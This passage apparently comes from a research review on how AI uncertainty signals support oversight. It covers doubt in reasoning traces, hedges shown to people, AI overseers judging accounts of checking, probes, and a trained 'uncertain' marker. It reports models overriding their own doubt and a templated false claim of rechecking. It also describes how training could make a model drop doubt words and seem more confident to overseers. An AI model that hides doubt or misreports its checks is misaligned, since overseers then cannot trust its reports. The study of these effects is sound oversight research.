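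Doubt can also disappear without the model having resolved it. No definite answer was justified in the TRAPSBench failures, so a model that expressed doubt about the evidence in its reasoning and then gave a definite answer had dropped a doubt it should have kept. In an extreme example from Pramono and colleagues, the final answer itself included "It's impossible to tell from this angle", followed by a claim that the die shows green. This was rare, and final answers usually didn't include the doubt.

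Reasoning affected the answers of two pairs of related models differently. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions each model declined to answer, first with ordinary instructions and then with a prompt telling it to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to admit when it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 49% | 78% |
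| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 34% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL Think, with reasoning | 29% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct, without reasoning | 38% | 66% |

With ordinary instructions, reasoning made Gemini more likely to decline and Qwen less likely, even though Qwen's failed traces expressed doubt slightly more often than Gemini's (24% against 20%). Pramono and colleagues describe Qwen as overriding its own doubt. The second column suggests that the instructions partly explain this, because the Qwen model with reasoning declined more often than the one without when the prompt invited it to. It wrongly declined 5.5% of answerable questions instead of 1.4%, a small increase.

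However, the researchers looked for doubt only in failures, so they can't say how often a doubt in the trace led the model to decline correctly. The two Qwen models were also trained differently, which could affect their answers in other ways.

Some commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning. The summary may leave out doubt that appeared in the full trace, or give a passing worry a full sentence, and outsiders can't check because they never see the trace. An overseer who has only summaries should measure error rates on summaries, because rates from full traces may not apply.

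### How people respond to hedges

People respond to doubt, and whether that helps depends on where the doubt appears. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. Participants judged whether the AI had picked the intended piece and whether they would accept the move. The AI was right about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions.

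| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| The message with a precise description of the piece | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| The same, with hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 50.2% | 60.1% |
| The original message and a view of the AI's board | 30.1% | 64.8% |

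With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. When the researchers added hedges only to wrong moves, participants accepted 34% of those moves, compared with 59% when the same moves were described without a hedge. Participants who saw these hedges distinguished right from wrong moves about as well as those who could see the board.

The researchers used the answer key to place these hedges, which no deployed system could do. When they placed hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, acceptance of hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Acceptance of hedged correct moves fell from 87% to 49%, but this result comes from only 13 moves, and the researchers did not test its significance separately. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because participants took the missing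 hedge as reassurance.

The main problem was that the model's uncertainty did no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones in this study (AUROC 0.50). About 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so the hedges carried almost no information. Participants still took them into account, as they would have needed to do to benefit from accurate hedges.

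A plain description of what the AI had done reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, about as much as well-placed hedges did. The description also left acceptance of correct moves almost unchanged. It may therefore be safer to show readers details they can check than a model's opinion of its own reliability. However, these hedges were in short messages to a partner, and participants couldn't ask follow-up questions. Readers of a long trace might treat doubt differently, since the trace usually includes the model's reply to that doubt.

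### How AI overseers respond to claims of checking

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that AI overseers, models that review another model's work, placed too little trust in an elaborate account of checking. They gave five overseers 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as being cheap and having good service. The recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one, in which case the overseer always saw a customer review that revealed the problem.

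The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and changed only the assistant's account of its work. There were four versions: no account, a four-step summary, a longer walk through each requirement, and that same walk with an added claim that the assistant had re-examined one requirement. When the recommendation was flawed, the claim was about the requirement it failed to meet, so the claim was false.

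Here the alarm is a rejection, so a false alarm is a rejected correct recommendation, and a more negative $c$ means readier rejection.

| Account of the work | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity, $d'$ | Criterion, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Longer walk-through | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walk-through with added claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

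The longer accounts made the overseers more suspicious but not much better at telling good work from bad. If they reviewed 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, giving them the walk-through instead of no account would prevent about seven missed errors and add about 105 wrongful rejections. The walk-through is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection.

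The increase varied widely between models. The false-alarm rate of one Qwen model rose from 58% to 96%, while that of Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 22% to 30% and that of Claude Opus 4.7 from 26% to 37%. The Qwen model was also almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9), so its stated confidence would not have helped an overseer spot the wrong rejections.

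In about 60% of wrongful rejections, the overseer's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated that reason and cut the Qwen model's false-alarm rate with the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. But in three of the five models, the rate still rose with the length of the account. They often rejected a recommendation because the reviews didn't confirm every requirement.

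The experiment shows that an overseer can't treat extra text about checking as harmless. If the text is there only to reassure, leaving it out may improve the review. The experiment doesn't show how an overseer would respond to expressions of doubt such as "Wait", because Chen and colleagues wrote the accounts from templates that claimed checks without expressing doubt. It also doesn't rule out that a confident account could hide an error, because the evidence against every flawed recommendation was in plain view.

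### Why traces are still worth reading

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) makes the general case for reading traces. It argues that traces in human language offer an unusual chance to catch AI misbehaviour early, although, like every other known method of oversight, reading them misses some. It recommends using traces alongside other safeguards, and warns that changes in how developers train models could remove that chance.

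The argument is strongest for problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. The text then has to contain the necessary information, even if its tone is misleading. A reader can ignore the word "Wait" and check any specific claim that follows it, such as "17 × 4 isn't 58." A phrase like "let me double-check" contains no result to verify.

Du and colleagues also found that only about 12% of a small Qwen model's wrong answers were already likely at the first step when its reasoning mode was on. For 59%, the likelihood rose gradually. An overseer has time to intervene when errors develop this way, at least if the text contains signs of them.

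Traces are less useful when something other than the reasoning determines the answer. Du and colleagues asked the same model to judge whether people had behaved badly in 100 everyday disputes. Without a hint about the answer in the prompt, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. Its reasoning could still look like deliberation even though most of it no longer affected the verdict.

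### Reading the model's internal state

An overseer with access to a model's activations can use a probe to look for doubt that the model leaves out of its text. Pramono and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, then tested them on types of question they had not seen. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.91. Most of the probes still worked on unanswerable questions that the model had answered confidently.

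These results somewhat overstate how well the probes work, because the researchers chose the best layer of the model for each test after seeing the results. On some pairs of question types, the probes performed close to chance. A probe also needs labelled examples and access to the model's internal activations, which most users of commercial models don't have. An overseer would have to retest the probe after each round of training, as with doubt words.

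### A marker trained to mean "uncertain"

Developers could train a model to use a signal with a defined meaning, instead of interpreting its habits of speech. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write "uncertain" in angle brackets whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable, so that another system could look up the missing facts.

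The reward depended on both the answer and the marker:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 5 | 3.5 |
| **Wrong answer** | −2 | 0 |

Let $q$ be the model's chance of being right. Its expected reward is $5q - 2(1-q) = 7q - 2$ without the marker and $3.5q$ with it. Writing the marker therefore pays when

$$3.5q > 7q - 2, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

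A model that maximised this reward would use the marker to mean "I am less than 57% likely to be right". An earlier version of the reward, with values of 5, 1, 0 and −1, would have set the threshold at 20%. The table compares the two versions on 1,100 held-out questions. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers marked | Right answers marked |
|---|---|---|---|
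| Untrained, told to use the marker | 29.7% | 39.3% | about 8% |
| Earlier reward (threshold 20%) | 48.7% | 61.2% | about 17% |
| Final reward (threshold 57%) | 46.6% | 76.0% | about 36% |

The trained model marked far more of its errors, but also far more of its right answers. The marker's sensitivity, $d'$, hardly changed, at about 1.1, 1.2 and 1.1. Training mainly made the model write the marker more readily, as expected from the higher threshold. This can still be worthwhile if missing an error is much worse than doing an unnecessary lookup. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from formatting, because in a separate test training raised the share of responses with a proper answer line from 59% to nearly 100%.

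The trained model still gave some wrong answers without the marker. When asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, it answered "golf" instead of water polo. It also added the marker to a correct answer, that England last won the World Cup in 1966, because of a quibble about the question's wording. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, it marked 94.6% of its responses, so the marker barely distinguished one answer from another.

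Guo and colleagues also report a system in which a probe decided at each marker whether to look something up. They say the system did a lookup for 88% of wrong answers, but their other figures imply that only about 76% of wrong answers contained a marker. The lower figure is the more cautious one to use.

Researchers trained a separate version of the model to state its confidence, $p$, after finishing its answer. The reward was $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the model's true chance of being right is $q$, its expected reward is $2pq - p^2$. This is highest when $p = q$, so the model does best by stating its true chance. On one test set, the share of wrong answers given with more than 50% confidence fell from 88.5% to 3.2%.

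Across five sets of factual questions, a system that used the marker to decide whether to look something up was about as accurate as one that used confidence. The marker version answered 40.9% correctly and looked something up for 61.4% of questions, while the confidence version answered 41.6% correctly and looked something up for 48.1%. The marker's advantage is that it appears before the answer is complete, so a system can act on a particular doubtful step.

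### Whether the signal survives further training

Guo and colleagues did not test whether the marker keeps its meaning when the model goes through more training for another purpose. Their reward makes the risk easy to calculate. Suppose later training keeps the original reward but adds a bonus $b$ to every response that contains the marker, or a penalty if $b$ is negative. The model then does best to write the marker when

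$$q < \frac{2 + b}{3.5}$$

| Bonus or penalty for the marker | When writing the marker pays |
|---|---|
| −2 | Never |
| −1 | Chance of being right below 29% |
| 0 | Chance of being right below 57% |
| +1 | Chance of being right below 86% |
| +1.5 | Whenever there is any chance of being wrong |

A preference for confident-sounding answers could act as such a penalty, for example if human raters score hedged responses lower. The marker would become rare even though the model was wrong as often as before. A bonus for sounding humble would put the marker on nearly everything. Guo and colleagues reported milder versions of both problems. Some of their early rewards led to too many markers, and others failed to produce a useful signal.

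The same reasoning applies to ordinary doubt words. If training penalises "Wait", a model can drop the word and express the same doubt in other words, as models did when Yu and colleagues blocked a list of such words. The model would then seem more confident to an overseer who counted doubt words, even though it made the same errors. If training rewards "Wait", a model can write it without checking anything.

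Training that rewards only right answers does not directly reward or penalize doubt words, and its effects on them have varied. In the runs that Kou and colleagues examined, it made "wait" a better sign of planted errors in one model and eliminated the word from another model's output. A developer who wants to use doubt as a warning has good reason to avoid rewarding or penalizing doubt words and to repeat the planted-error test at each checkpoint.

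A trained marker needs more protection, because its meaning depends on a reward that later training might omit. If later training rewarded only the final answer, using the marker would not affect the reward, and the model's threshold for using it could drift. Researchers could test this by continuing to train Guo and colleagues' model with rewards only for right answers and measuring, at regular intervals, how often it marks wrong answers and how often it marks right ones.
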